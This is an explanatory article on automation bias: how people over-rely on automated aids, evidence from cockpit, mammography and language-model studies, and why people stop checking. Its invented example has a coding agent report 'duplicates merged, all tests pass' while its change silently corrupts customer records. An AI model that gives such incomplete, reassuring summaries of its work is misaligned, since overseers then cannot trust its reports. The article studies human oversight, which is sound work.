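# Automation bias and the "just a tool" excuse: how people rely on automated systems, judge their errors and supervise AI coding assistants

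## What is automation bias, and what does "just a tool" excuse?

Automation bias means using an automated system's output in place of one's own checking, which leads to errors when the system is wrong. Researchers in human factors, the study of how people work with machines, have looked for it in pilots, plant operators and radiologists. The same question now arises for software developers who approve code written by an AI system. The research also covers the opposite failing, ignoring a machine that is right, and how people judge a machine's mistakes. In arguments about such mistakes, someone usually says the machine is "just a tool", but people mean quite different things by it.

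An invented case will help to distinguish them. A developer at a mail-order company asks a coding agent, an AI system that plans, edits files and runs commands over many steps, to clear duplicate entries out of the customer database. The agent writes a change that merges any two records with the same e-mail address, runs the company's tests and returns a short summary saying that the duplicates are merged and all tests pass. The developer reads the summary, scrolls past the edited lines and approves the change. None of the tests includes two customers who share an e-mail address, but the real database has several hundred such customers, mostly couples and small firms. Overnight, the change combines their orders and delivery details. The company finds out four days later, when a woman rings to ask why her former husband's parcels are coming to her flat. The database's documentation included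 a warning that households share e-mail addresses, and the faulty line had been on the developer's screen for perhaps two seconds. At the meeting afterwards, someone says that the agent is "just a tool".

### The vocabulary of error

The US Federal Aviation Administration's design standard for aviation systems, *Automation* (2003), defines automation as a device or system independently doing something that a human formerly did. Lee and See's *Trust in automation* defines it by the work it does, which is selecting data, transforming information, making decisions or controlling processes. A definition that suits both is a machine or program doing a task, or part of one, that a person would otherwise do. "Would otherwise" is safer than "formerly" because nobody at the mail-order company had ever merged those records by hand. Both the agent and an autopilot holding an altitude are automation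 under this definition.

A decision aid is a system that recommends or warns while a person makes the final decision, such as a cockpit display that advises the pilot to shut down an engine. A coding agent falls somewhere between a decision aid and a system that does the job itself. It does the whole job, then gives the developer the result as a recommendation to accept or refuse.

In *Automation*, a final report to NASA on a programme of cockpit-style experiments, Skitka divides the resulting errors by what the machine did. A person makes an omission error by missing a problem because the automated aid did not flag it. For example, a gauge runs into the red, no alert sounds, and the pilot does not notice. A person makes a commission error by following a wrong automated recommendation even though better information was available. For example, the aid advises shutting down an engine, and the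 pilot does so although the engine's own gauges read normal. Skitka's definition of a commission error covers both a developer who never reads the matching line and one who reads it, has a doubt, and assumes the agent must have had a reason.

The customer-record case contains errors of both kinds. The developer accepted the agent's change against a written warning, which is a commission error, and did not think about shared addresses because no test had failed, which is an omission error. *Why are people's decisions sometimes worse with computer support?* (Alberdi, Strigini and colleagues, 2009) connects these two kinds of error with Joachim Meyer's distinction between "compliance", when an operator acts on a warning, and "reliance", when an operator does nothing because the system indicates that all is well. Lee and See use "reliance" more widely, for engaging automation at all. The wider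 sense is more convenient here, so reliance will mean acting on a system's output or leaving a task to it.

A mistake counts as a commission error only if the person had better information available, a condition that is easier to meet in a laboratory than in an office. Skitka told her participants that the aid could be wrong and that their other instruments were always accurate, so they could check the aid at a glance. A developer has no such instrument and has to read the code and work out what it would do to data that is not on the screen, which may take an hour. The fault in the merge was a silent defect, meaning an error in code that the available automatic checks do not reveal. If the documentation had carried no warning and no reasonable amount of reading would have exposed the problem, the developer would still have approved a bad change, but it would be a stretch to call that automation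 bias.

Complacency is monitoring an automated system less closely than its actual reliability warrants. A ship's crew are complacent if they stop checking the navigation display against other bearings even though they know the unit sometimes loses its signal. A bad outcome alone doesn't establish complacency, because that depends on how much monitoring the system warranted. A quick look at the agent's next change may have been a fair use of the developer's time if the previous two thousand were sound, but not if one in twenty had needed repair. Alberdi and colleagues point out that researchers disagree about what complacency is and how to measure it. They also cite the psychologist Neville Moray's objection that the term suggests the operator is at fault, when the problem often lies in the tool. Explaining the corrupted records by the developer's complacency therefore already partly blames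 the developer. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of the experimental work, treats complacency and automation bias as overlapping phenomena, with attention central to both.

In 1997, Parasuraman and Riley supplied two broader terms, misuse for relying on automation too much and disuse for relying on it too little. Misuse in this sense does not imply bad intent. Lee and See give the example of the cruise ship Royal Majesty, whose crew let it drift off course for 24 hours after its automated navigation system malfunctioned, until it ran aground. Their example of disuse is paper-mill operators who rejected automated controllers and so lost much of the benefit. The developer's approval was misuse, and it would be disuse if the company now banned the agent even from work that it does better than the staff.

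Parasuraman and Riley also used the term "abuse" for designers and managers automating a function without due regard for how it affects the people left working with it. Suppose the mail-order company had halved its review team when it bought the agent, then set each developer a quota of forty approvals a day. On their account, much of the misuse would stem from those decisions, and an inquiry into only the two seconds the developer took would miss them.

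Most of these terms come from aviation and process control. Skitka writes that the aviation industry automated its flight systems because so many accidents had been blamed on human error. She and Kathleen Mosier, working at NASA's Ames Research Center, studied whether the new aids removed human errors or created different ones. Mosier and colleagues introduced the phrase "automation bias" in a study of pilots in simulated flight. Research then extended to medicine, where Alberdi and colleagues examined a system that marks suspicious areas on mammograms for a radiologist to judge. They observe that automation was by then increasingly used to support expert judgement rather than simply take over a function. AI systems that write text and code have since made the subject relevant to ordinary office work. Research on blame developed partly separately, in philosophy and computer ethics, which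 is one reason its findings do not always fit with those on how people use automation.

### Reliance, trust and blame

After the incident, the company's staff might ask whether to keep using the agent, how good they now think it is, or who was at fault. The first question is about what researchers call reliance, the second is about trust, and the third is about blame. Much confusion comes from treating an answer to one as an answer to another.

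Lee and See insist that "trust is an attitude and reliance is a behavior." Trust is the expectation that the system will perform well, and in their fuller definition it arises only when the outcome is uncertain and the person has something to lose. They borrow a sequence from the social psychologists Icek Ajzen and Martin Fishbein, in which beliefs about the system (it got the last fifty changes right) shape an attitude, the attitude shapes an intention to use the system, and the intention leads to action if circumstances allow. Trust guides reliance but doesn't determine it, because circumstances often interfere. An operator may trust the automation and mean to use it but have no time to switch it on, or find that setting it up takes more effort than it saves. Workload and confidence in one's own skill also affect reliance.

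People can also rely on a tool they don't trust. A developer may think the agent mediocre and approve its work anyway, because thirty changes are waiting and the release is tomorrow. Alberdi and colleagues write that automation bias in mammogram reading could coexist with readers' self-reported mistrust of the tool. A company that lectures its developers on the fallibility of AI may therefore reduce their trust in it but hardly change how much they rely on it.

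Blame is the judgement that someone or something is at fault for a bad outcome, and it is distinct from responsibility and accountability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* lists accountability, liability, blameworthiness, role-responsibility and causality among the notions that overlap with moral responsibility. In the customer-record case, these apply to different parties: the agent's code caused the damage, the developer's role included approving changes, and the company may be liable to its customers. In most of the psychological studies, responsibility is the share in an outcome, good or bad, that people assign to a person or system, and researchers measure it in different ways. Accountability is the expectation that one will have to justify one's decisions to others. It exists before anything goes wrong, so it might change how carefully a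 person checks.

Blame and reliance vary separately. One manager might blame nobody, since the tests were reasonable and the defect obscure, and still take the agent off all work that touches customer data. Another might reprimand the developer for approving the agent's work at a glance, but keep using the agent because it saves the team a day a week. Continued use by itself doesn't show whether the staff have forgiven the agent's error or blame it but have no alternative.

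### Three things people mean by "just a tool"

Programmers currently use the phrase. In January 2026 the developers of the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, were arguing over guidelines for machine-generated contributions. Lorenzo Stoakes, a kernel developer, called it silly to think of language models as just another tool, because that implied the kernel was immune to the problems they bring. Linus Torvalds (2026), replying in the mailing-list thread *Documentation*, wrote that people who submit "AI slop", careless machine-made patches, would never label it as such, so documentation could not stop them. He asked for a "just a tool" statement because he wanted kernel documentation to side neither with people who expect AI to bring disaster nor with people who expect it to transform programming. By July he was writing, in a post that Willison (2026) reproduced, that "AI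 is a tool, just like other tools we use".

Torvalds and Stoakes were debating project policy. In the meeting about the customer records, something has already gone wrong, and someone who uses the same words could be making any of three claims.

The speaker may mean that the error does not count against the tool. Everyone knows software has faults, so one bad merge is no reason to think less of the agent. This implies that people lose less trust in a machine than in a colleague who makes the same mistake, which indirectly affects how much they rely on it. As a general rule, that conflicts with algorithm aversion, the well-known idea that people avoid an algorithm after seeing it err, even when it outperforms the human alternative.

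Or the speaker may mean that the developer is at fault, because tools do not make choices. In *Mind the gap*, Gunkel (2017) describes the philosophical view behind this, the instrumental theory of technology. On that theory, a device of any complexity, from a corkscrew to a computer, is a means to ends that humans set, so whatever happens through it is the doing of a human, whether the designer, the manufacturer or the user. Gunkel cites the proverb about the poor carpenter who blames his tools. The proverb is narrower than the theory because it covers only the user's responsibility and leaves out the toolmaker's.

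Institutions have turned this reading into rules. The FAA's standard keeps the user in command of automated systems partly because "it is ultimately the user who is responsible for the task". The Linux kernel documentation's *AI Coding Assistants* page bars AI agents from adding the sign-off that certifies a contribution's legal origin. The human who submits the code must review all of it and take full responsibility, so the kernel's developers treat a coding assistant like any other tool in assigning responsibility. They treat it differently for disclosure, asking contributors to name the AI model that assisted them but not to list basic tools such as compilers and editors.

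Gunkel doubts that the instrumental theory covers every machine. Following Marx, he distinguishes a tool, which a worker uses, from a machine, which replaces the worker. Self-driving technology replaces the driver and leaves the car much as it was. In 2016 the US road-safety regulator told Google that, for the company's design, it would interpret "driver" as the self-driving system. The same doubt applies to the coding agent, which did the work a programmer would have done and left the developer in a role like a supervisor's. This weakens the inference from "this is technology" to "the person who pressed the button is at fault", though it does not show that the agent is to blame.

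The remaining claim is that the developer is excused because the tool did it. Gunkel quotes the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum, who in 1996 called this "the computer as scapegoat" and gave the everyday examples of a bank clerk blaming the computer for an error and a student blaming it for a late paper. She worried that people who have found one explanation stop looking for others, so no human has to answer for the harm. But if the machine is only a tool, it cannot have acted in the sense that would excuse the developer. The excuse works only if the machine is enough of an agent to be at fault but not enough of one for anyone to pursue the matter.

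These are separate empirical claims, and evidence for one may not support another. To test whether people discount a tool's errors, a researcher has to attribute the same error to a machine and to a person, then measure how much people's opinion of the source falls and whether they keep using it. To test the claims about fault, a researcher has to compare blame. In the case of the faulty merge, half the participants could read that an agent wrote the code and half that a junior colleague did, with the same developer approving it after the same glance. Participants who believe that tools do not choose should blame the developer more in the agent version, because nobody else can share the blame, while those who accept the excuse should blame the developer less.

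Much of the evidence on blame comes from vignette studies like this one, in which people read a short invented case and rate it. These raters have nothing at stake, and a developer explaining the corrupted records to an employer may reason differently. The comparison also would not show whether the word "tool" has any effect. To test that, a researcher must keep the case the same and change only what the agent is called.

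## How often do people accept automated output that is wrong?

In experiments, people have accepted wrong automated output from about a third of the time to almost every time. The figure depends on who takes part, how much work it takes to check the output and which cases the researchers count. In most of the experiments, researchers supply an aid that is usually right, make it fail on chosen occasions and record who notices.

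### Students in a simulated cockpit

Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick published the best-known of these experiments in 1999, and Skitka's NASA report describes the design and results. Eighty undergraduates each flew eight simulated flights of just over eight minutes. They used a joystick to keep a symbol for their aircraft lined up with a moving circle, a task that never paused and took most of their attention. They also had to press a button whenever the aircraft passed a marker on a map, and another when a gauge moved into its red zone. Half the students had an automated monitoring aid that showed on the screen when these events happened and which button to press. The other half had only the map and the gauges.

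The aid gave the right instruction on 88 of the 100 events in the flights. On six it gave no instruction although the student needed to act, so the student could make an omission error. On the remaining six it gave an instruction that the map or gauges contradicted, so the student could make a commission error. Skitka had warned the aided students about both kinds of failure, and they knew that the map and gauges were always right.

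Aided students missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, or 41%. Students without an aid missed 0.18 of the same six, or 3%. Aided students also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, or 65%. Only one of them resisted all six, and nearly a quarter followed every one. (Skitka's discussion puts aided students' accuracy on the unannounced events at 65%, but her own average implies 59%. The trade publication Aviation Today, reporting on the 1999 paper, also gives a miss rate of 41%.)

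Afterwards, the students estimated that the aid had announced about 81% of events and that about 82% of its instructions had been right. The true figure for both was 94%. They followed the aid's mistakes even though they underrated its accuracy, so a survey of their trust would have been a poor predictor of how much they relied on it.

Boredom from watching gauges cannot be the only reason students missed events, because students without an aid would then have missed just as many.

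### Professional pilots

In a study published in 1998, Mosier, Skitka and their colleagues tested professional pilots used to highly automated cockpits, who may take a simulated flight more seriously than undergraduates working for course credit. According to Aviation Today, the pilots flew simulated flights from Los Angeles to San Francisco, on displays very similar to those of a Boeing 747-400. Before the flight, the researchers reminded them that five other indicators could confirm an engine fire. During the flight, the alerting system falsely reported an engine fire, and virtually all the pilots shut down an engine. On a questionnaire afterwards, the same pilots answered that such a message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire, and that without other signs it would be safer to leave the engine running.

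Caution might explain part of this, since a pilot who ignores a real fire has more to lose than one who shuts down a healthy engine. In one of Skitka's later experiments, 61 students imagined supervising a nuclear reactor whose computer and gauges disagreed about whether it was overheating. They tended to side with whichever one called for a shutdown, almost equally strongly whether it was the computer or the gauges. A false fire alarm therefore tests people's readiness to act on any alarm as well as their deference to a machine. But caution is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because the pilots themselves judged that the safer course was the one they had not taken.

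Other evidence suggests that the equipment makes a difference. Aviation Today reports that in a study by other researchers, 25% of pilots with traditional paper checklists shut down an engine, compared with 75% of crews with auto-sensing equipment.

When the pilots in the 1998 study explained their decisions, they were also likely to "remember" cues that they would have expected but that had not been there. They may have believed during the flight that they had seen these cues, or their memories may have added them later. Either way, someone's sincere statement that they checked is weak evidence that they did. If the developer who approved the customer-record merge recalled reading the matching rule carefully, the company would still need to look at the review log.

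The same study tested whether making pilots accountable for their performance would help, and the experimenters' demands made no significant difference.

### Does a second person help?

Airliners have two pilots, and many organisations ask a second person to check important work. If two people each independently miss 31% of unannounced events, both should miss the same event only about 10% of the time.

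Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found that two-person crews were as prone to both omission and commission errors as people working alone. The 144 students formed 48 pairs and 48 solo crews, and flew four flights with a total of six unannounced events and six wrong instructions. Across all conditions, crews missed an average of 1.85 events (31%, omission errors) and followed 3.25 wrong instructions (54%, commission errors). A companion study at NASA's Ames Research Center also found automation bias in pairs of pilots, but it had no solo group for comparison.

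In each pair of students, only the "pilot" pressed the buttons. The "co-pilot" was expected to help with monitoring and also work through 75 multiplication problems, which stood in for a real co-pilot's other duties. The result therefore applies best to a colleague who monitors someone's work while busy with other tasks. A second person with nothing else to do might catch more errors.

The researchers also varied the training. They told some students that they could check the aid's instructions, told others that they must, and taught a third group about omission and commission errors and how to avoid them. The third group followed 43% of the wrong instructions, compared with 55% for those told that they must check and 64% for those told only that they could. No form of training reduced omission errors. Adding the word "Verify" to every instruction on the screen had no effect on either kind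 of error.

### How an aid can mislead people and still help them

In the 1999 experiment, students with the aid did better overall than students without it, responding correctly to an average of 88.67 out of 100 events, compared with 83.68. Accounts of the experiment often leave this out. Aviation Today's, for example, gives only the error rates. In the table, which breaks down these totals, the results for the 88 events and the overall totals come directly from Skitka, and the other figures are calculated from her error counts or by subtraction.

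| What the aid did | Events | Correct without the aid | Correct with the aid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gave the right instruction | 88 | 71.85 | 83.03 |
| Stayed silent | 6 | 5.82 | 3.56 |
| Gave a wrong instruction | 6 | about 6 | 2.08 |
| All events | 100 | 83.68 | 88.67 |

With the aid, students gave about 11 more correct responses on the events it handled well and about six fewer on the events it got wrong. The net gain was about five, but automation bias still caused the loss of six.

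Whether the aid helps overall depends on how often it fails. Each event it handled well added about 0.13 correct responses per student, while each failure removed about 0.52, four times as many. At those rates, the gains and losses cancel out when the aid fails on about one event in five. With an aid that failed on 30 events in 100, a student would have given six or seven fewer correct responses than with no aid.

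This calculation is rough because it assumes that people would treat a worse aid exactly as they treated this one, when they would probably learn to doubt it. A better aid raises the opposite problem. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, which concerns software that warns doctors about unsafe prescriptions, notes that highly accurate automation makes automation bias more frequent. Improving the aid would then reduce the total number of errors but make people less likely to catch those that remain. The calculation also treats every error as equally serious, so an aid that prevented fifty trivial errors and caused one fatal one would count as an improvement.

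### Doctors and AI advice

*Trusting the Tool* (2026) summarises a systematic review of clinical decision support, software that advises doctors on diagnosis or treatment. The review found that incorrect advice leads to commission errors, in which doctors follow the wrong advice. It also found that the way the software presents its advice and the effort needed to verify it both affect these errors.

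*Automated Contouring and Planning in Radiation Therapy* cites a study of a computerised diagnostic system in which clinicians gave up their own correct decision for the computer's wrong advice in 6% of cases. The figure for Skitka's students was 65%, but much of the gap arises because the 6% is a share of all cases, while the 65% is a share only of the occasions when the aid gave a wrong instruction. Skitka's students followed a wrong instruction in about 4% of all 100 events. A hospital needs the rate across all cases to know how much harm a system causes, and the rate among the system's errors to know whether its doctors would catch one.

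*Augmentation or erosion?* describes a mammography experiment, published by Dratsch and colleagues in 2023, in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms alongside suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The researchers had actually chosen the suggestions themselves. Each suggestion was a category on BI-RADS, the standard scale for grading how suspicious a breast image looks. The first ten were all correct, to establish the system's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

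Inexperienced radiologists graded 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the automated suggestion was right, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. Accuracy fell from 81.3% to 24.8% among moderately experienced radiologists, and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. Expertise helped, but even the most experienced group misgraded more than half of the mammograms that came with a wrong suggestion.

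The higher figures come from cases where the suggestion was right, so the drop combines the harm from bad suggestions with the help from good ones. Separating the two requires a baseline showing how people perform with no suggestion. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a simulated diagnostic study of 223 healthcare professionals that included this baseline. Correct AI support greatly improved their decisions, and incorrect recommendations reduced their accuracy to significantly below the baseline.

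### Advice from language models

A grading system like the one in the mammography experiment gives a category, but a language model can also argue for its answer and cite sources. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, tested how this affects doctors' judgement. They built CORA, a system that searches medical texts and answers questions with linked citations. Forty-six physicians working in dermatology each answered 16 multiple-choice questions. They first answered alone, then saw CORA's answer and its sources, judged whether the sources supported that answer, and could then change their own answer.

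With CORA's help, physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right ones to wrong ones. When physicians started with the right answer and CORA's was wrong, they gave up their own answer 35.4% of the time.

Chanda and colleagues argue that this is not automation bias, in which people would almost never resist wrong advice. That definition is too strict, because Skitka's students resisted about a third of the wrong instructions in one of the experiments that established the effect. It makes more sense to treat automation bias as a matter of degree, and on that view the physicians showed less of it than the students did.

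One reason may be that the physicians had to commit to an answer before they saw CORA's. *Trusting the Tool* lists deciding first among the measures that reduce over-reliance. A doctor who opens the chatbot before forming a view may be easier to mislead.

Citations seemed to matter a great deal. When CORA was wrong, physicians kept their correct answer in 23 of 25 cases where they saw no support for the wrong answer in its sources, but in only 8 of 23 where they thought at least one source supported it. The numbers are small, and the researchers did not assign the supporting citations at random, so a persuasive wrong answer might have led physicians both to see support in the sources and to change their minds. Even so, the finding suggests that citations may not be a reliable way for users to check a model's work, since these physicians did look at the sources and some became more convinced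 of the wrong answer.

Unlike Chanda and colleagues, who could not control when CORA made mistakes, researchers running a randomised trial can decide who receives bad advice. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a trial designed to compare physicians who received erroneous recommendations with those who received error-free ones. All the physicians had training in AI and could choose whether to use the model, which makes the trial a demanding test of automation bias. The review *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* reports that a randomised controlled study found significant automation bias in the diagnostic reasoning of physicians using a state-of-the-art language model, even when the model was wrong.

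### Is the effect specific to machines?

Skitka's experiment compared students who had an automated aid with students who had no help, so it does not establish her conclusion that automation bias is unique to settings with an automated aid. A human assistant who called out most events, missed six and misreported another six might have led students into the same errors. To find out, researchers have to keep the advice the same and change only its supposed source.

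*Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) summarises an experiment in which Gaube and colleagues gave participants advice written by humans but labelled some of it as coming from an AI. Inaccurate advice made participants significantly less accurate whichever label it carried. This suggests that part of what the medical experiments call automation bias is a general tendency to go along with advice. If so, a hospital worried about doctors deferring to software should also worry about them deferring to confident colleagues.

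*Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* still calls the matter unsettled, because some research on attitudes to algorithms predicts that people will tolerate a machine's errors less than a person's, while other research predicts that they will rely on a machine more than on a person.

Skitka also tested whether people prefer to follow a computer over ordinary instruments. Students read about three imagined emergencies, in an aircraft, a car and the nuclear plant, in which a computer and a set of gauges disagreed. They also read how reliable each one was, then chose which to follow. On a scale from −1 (always the gauges) to +1 (always the computer), the averages were 0.01, −0.01 and 0.04, so students as a group had no preference for the computer when they had both readings.

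Those averages hide differences between individuals. In the aircraft version, one cluster of students favoured the computer and another favoured the gauges equally strongly. The average result of an experiment that compares labels could hide a similar split, with some people deferring more to an AI and others more to a person.

A much larger experiment suggests that such differences matter. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review that more than 100 experts helped to prepare, describes how 2,784 participants labelled data with the help of suggestions marked as coming from an AI system. Participants with more favourable attitudes towards AI were less likely to correct wrong suggestions. Some of them may be more trusting of any advice, and ruling that out would require a matching group whose suggestions were marked as coming from a person.

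Label experiments of this kind test how people respond to advice they receive, so they provide evidence about commission errors. They don't show whether people stop watching for problems more readily when the lookout is a machine than when it is a person. Testing that would require an automated alarm and a human lookout that miss the same events, and neither Skitka's experiments nor Gaube's included that comparison.

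### What the rates leave out

None of these percentages applies directly to a workplace. Skitka's participants were students who had at most ten minutes of practice and nothing at stake. The pilots' results show that expertise and professional habits do not remove the problem, but the "virtually all" figure comes from a single staged emergency.

The researchers also made their aids fail often, because an experiment with one error in ten thousand cases would take years. Skitka's aid failed on 12 of 100 events, and the mammography suggestions were wrong in 12 of 40 cases. Frequent errors inflate the total harm, but they also give people more chances to learn that the aid is fallible. The experiments may therefore understate how readily people accept a rare error from a system that has been right for months.

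Checking was also unusually easy in the flight experiments. In the data-labelling experiment that Bengio and colleagues describe, people were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when correcting it took extra effort, as it does in most professional work.

Bengio and colleagues conclude that automation bias persists with new AI tools, and that evidence of it in the use of generative AI has grown since their previous report in January 2025. They add that its size and persistence appear to vary with the task, the interface and accountability. Researchers still have limited access to records of how people use AI systems in practice, and few studies have followed users over long periods.

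## Why do people stop checking?

People who stop checking an automated system usually have other tasks that need their attention. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a 2010 review by Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey, bases its explanation on this competition for attention. Earlier researchers had mostly treated automation bias as a fault in how people weigh advice.

People start checking less when tasks compete for their attention. An operator who has to steer, manage fuel and watch an automated monitor cannot look at everything at once, and the monitor is the obvious thing to neglect because it is meant to need less attention. The operator looks at it less often and nothing goes wrong, since the automation is nearly always right, which seems to confirm that looking less was safe. Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision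 Aids*, describe this as a self-reinforcing loop. Good advice raises trust, people who trust the automation put less effort into checking it, and nothing goes wrong when they check less. A failure lowers trust, and they expected one failure to outweigh many successes.

That can happen only if the operator notices the failure. For four days, the customer-record merge looked like another success to the developer who approved it. If the woman had never phoned about the parcels, the developer would have learned that a quick glance was enough.

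This also happens without automation. Aerossurance's *Complacency*, an article on accident investigations, quotes British rail investigators on a near miss outside Doncaster in 2015. A track team had walked back from a job without incident while trains were running, and assumed they could do the same after lunch.

### Steady reliability and competing tasks

In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) tested how well people monitor automation with and without other work to do. Forty people used a flight simulation on a personal computer for four half-hour sessions. In the multi-task version, they kept a target centred with a joystick and managed fuel by hand while an automated routine monitored the engine gauges and corrected malfunctions.

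*Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992) gives more detail about an experiment of this design with 24 adults. Sixteen malfunctions occurred in every ten-minute block. For some participants the routine corrected 14 of them (87.5%) in every block, and for others it corrected nine (56.25%). For the rest it alternated between 14 and nine from block to block. When the routine missed a malfunction, the participant had ten seconds to spot the stray pointer and press a key. The experimenters told everyone to concentrate on the other two tasks but also to supervise the routine, which they said was not completely reliable.

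The groups did not differ significantly in the first ten minutes. After the fourth block, participants whose routine varied in reliability were catching more than 80% of its failures, while detection stayed low among those whose routine had constant reliability. The experimenters switched the routine off for the last 20 minutes. The constant-reliability group improved but still did not catch up with the other group.

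Parasuraman and colleagues found that people detected automation failures very efficiently when monitoring was their only task, whether or not the automation's reliability was constant. So trust in the machine cannot be the only reason people miss failures. Incident reports from working pilots also suggest this. Gawron's *Nothing Can Go Wrong* (2019) reviews an analysis of 143 aviation incidents in which distraction by another task was the most common reason for failing to monitor. The analysts counted over-reliance on automation as a separate, less common reason.

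To explain why constant reliability would matter, Parasuraman and colleagues borrowed the psychologist Ellen Langer's idea that people form a fixed view of a device when they first meet it and then stop revising it. It is harder to settle on a view of a routine whose performance keeps changing. They were surprised that participants whose routine failed seven times per block did no better than those whose routine failed twice. The loop doesn't easily explain this result, because frequent failures should break it.

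Bagheri and Jamieson (2004), in *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments*, note that nobody told participants when they had missed a failure, which may explain the result. The pointer reset itself after ten seconds, so a participant who overlooked five of seven failures would have seen only two and might have thought the routine fairly good. However, Bagheri and Jamieson's own replication did not reproduce the surprising result, as only the group with constant high reliability did worse than the others.

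### Not looking, discounting, and looking without taking in

Manzey and colleagues designed a task that could distinguish people who never looked at the contrary evidence from people who looked at it and overruled it, which an error count cannot do. Engineering students supervised a simulated life-support system for a space capsule, with an automated aid that diagnosed faults. They could check each diagnosis against tank levels, flow rates and graphs, but each reading appeared only when they clicked on it, and only for ten seconds. The computer logged which readings each student opened, and the researchers had worked out beforehand which ones were needed to confirm or refute each diagnosis.

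In the first experiment, 42 students worked with one of three versions of the aid. The aid diagnosed 18 faults correctly and got the next one wrong. Of the 42 students, 18 followed the wrong diagnosis. The fault was not especially hard, since 13 of the 14 students working without an aid identified it correctly.

Seven of the 18 had not opened all the necessary readings. The other 11 had opened them all and still followed the aid. The log showed that students who caught the error spent more time on each reading than they did when the aid was right, while those who missed it spent no more time than usual. Someone who noticed a contradiction and followed the aid anyway would probably have paused first, so the steady pace suggested that most of these students had not noticed one.

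For a more direct test, the researchers tested 88 more students and stopped the simulation as soon as each had accepted or rejected a wrong diagnosis. They then asked which readings the student had opened and what the readings had shown. Eleven students had accepted the diagnosis, and the researchers compared their answers with the log to group them as follows.

| Route to the error | Log of readings | Student's account | Students |
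|---|---|---|---|
| Not looking | At least one necessary reading unopened | Not needed to classify the error | 6 |
| Looking and discounting | All necessary readings opened | Reported the contradiction correctly | 1 |
| Looking without taking in | All necessary readings opened | Could not report correctly what they showed | 4 |

The one student who knew about the contradiction could give no clear reason for accepting the aid's diagnosis. Three of the four who had looked at the readings without taking them in said that the nitrogen flow was at its standard level, as the wrong diagnosis implied, when it was actually much lower. Only four of the 77 students who rejected the diagnosis failed to recall all the necessary readings.

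These numbers are very small, and the questionnaire measured only what the students remembered. A student might have seen the low flow, accepted the diagnosis anyway and later misremembered the reading as consistent with it, as the airline pilots may have done with their engine fire. The timing in the first experiment is evidence against this, although it came from different students. Manzey and colleagues also thought it unlikely that the first group had interpreted the readings as supporting the aid, because the readings contradicted it so clearly. But three students later reported exactly the value expected under the wrong diagnosis, so expectation probably had some effect.

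The distinction matters for display design because showing every reading from the start would help people who never clicked, but would do little for people who looked at the decisive reading and failed to register it. More readings would only give them more to skim. Similarly, a review tool that logs which files a developer has opened would have counted the glance at the customer-record merge as a check.

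### When a check is worth making

Checking less is sometimes sensible. Checks take time and most find nothing, and few people think they should check a pocket calculator's sums by hand. Whether a check is worth making depends on how likely an error is and how much harm the check could prevent.

Let p be the chance that a piece of work contains a serious error, d the chance that a check would find it, L the loss if nobody does, and c the cost of the check. Checking pays when

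p × d × L > c

Suppose 2% of a coding agent's changes contain a serious error, a careful review catches half of these errors, and each one missed takes 20 hours to fix. A review then saves an average of 0.02 × 0.5 × 20 = 0.2 hours, or 12 minutes, so it is worth doing only if it takes less time than that. If the agent improves and only 0.5% of its changes contain a serious error, the average saving falls to three minutes. A developer who cuts review time from ten minutes per change to two may therefore be adjusting to a better tool rather than becoming complacent.

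The result of this calculation depends on its inputs, including whose losses are counted. The loss may fall mainly on people other than the person checking. If the developer bears two of the 20 hours and customers and colleagues bear the rest, then at an error rate of 2% a review is worth just over a minute to the developer and 12 minutes to everyone together. Cutting the review short could then be rational for the developer but bad for the company.

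Checking takes effort as well as time. Grier et al. (2003) cite evidence that tedious monitoring tasks impose a substantial mental burden, although psychologists had long thought people did poorly on them because they demanded too little. A tired developer may find even ten minutes of close reading hard. Manzey and colleagues also found that people did less of the necessary checking when it was more laborious. Students completed 97.6% of the steps for the simplest faults but 91.1% for the most complex, where they also had to adjust the system and watch how it responded. The shortfall was greatest with the version of the aid that carried out repairs itself.

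People also have to estimate the error rate, and checking less distorts the estimate. Suppose the true rate is 2%, and the developer reviews every other change and finds half the errors in those. The developer then finds an error in only 0.5% of all changes. If the remaining errors stay hidden, 0.5% will look like the agent's error rate, and the apparent value of a review will drop from 12 minutes to three, although the agent hasn't improved. The developer then reviews less and finds even fewer errors. Each step is reasonable given what the developer has seen, but together they form the self-amplifying loop that Manzey and colleagues describe.

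Real changes in reliability are hard to notice too. *Psychometric Characterization of Silent Reliability Degradation Detection in Automated Decision Aids* reanalyses an experiment in which 60 people used aids whose reliability stayed the same or fell by 5% or 10%. When the drop was small, participants were less likely to report a failure if the aid had started at 90% reliability than at 75%.

### What would prove complacency?

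Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki objected to the 1993 experiment on the grounds that missed signals don't prove complacency. A person dividing attention perfectly among three tasks will still miss some. To show that people were complacent, researchers have to compare how often they checked the system with how often they ideally should have.

Bagheri and Jamieson tried to make that comparison by repeating the multi-task experiment with 24 participants and an eye tracker. The group with constant high reliability caught the fewest failures and looked at the gauges significantly less than the others, which seems at first to confirm the original account.

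They then worked out an ideal pattern of looking. In a pilot study, people glanced at one task at a fixed rate, paced by a metronome, and the researchers recorded how performance improved as the glances became more frequent. They used these results to score each task on a scale from 1, for complete failure, down towards 0, for perfect performance. They then looked for the way of dividing one glance per second among the three tasks that gave the lowest total score. The best division was to look at the gauges about every 4.3 seconds, the joystick task every 1.5 seconds and the fuel display every 8.5 seconds. It was almost the same whether the automation corrected 87.5% or 56.25% of malfunctions.

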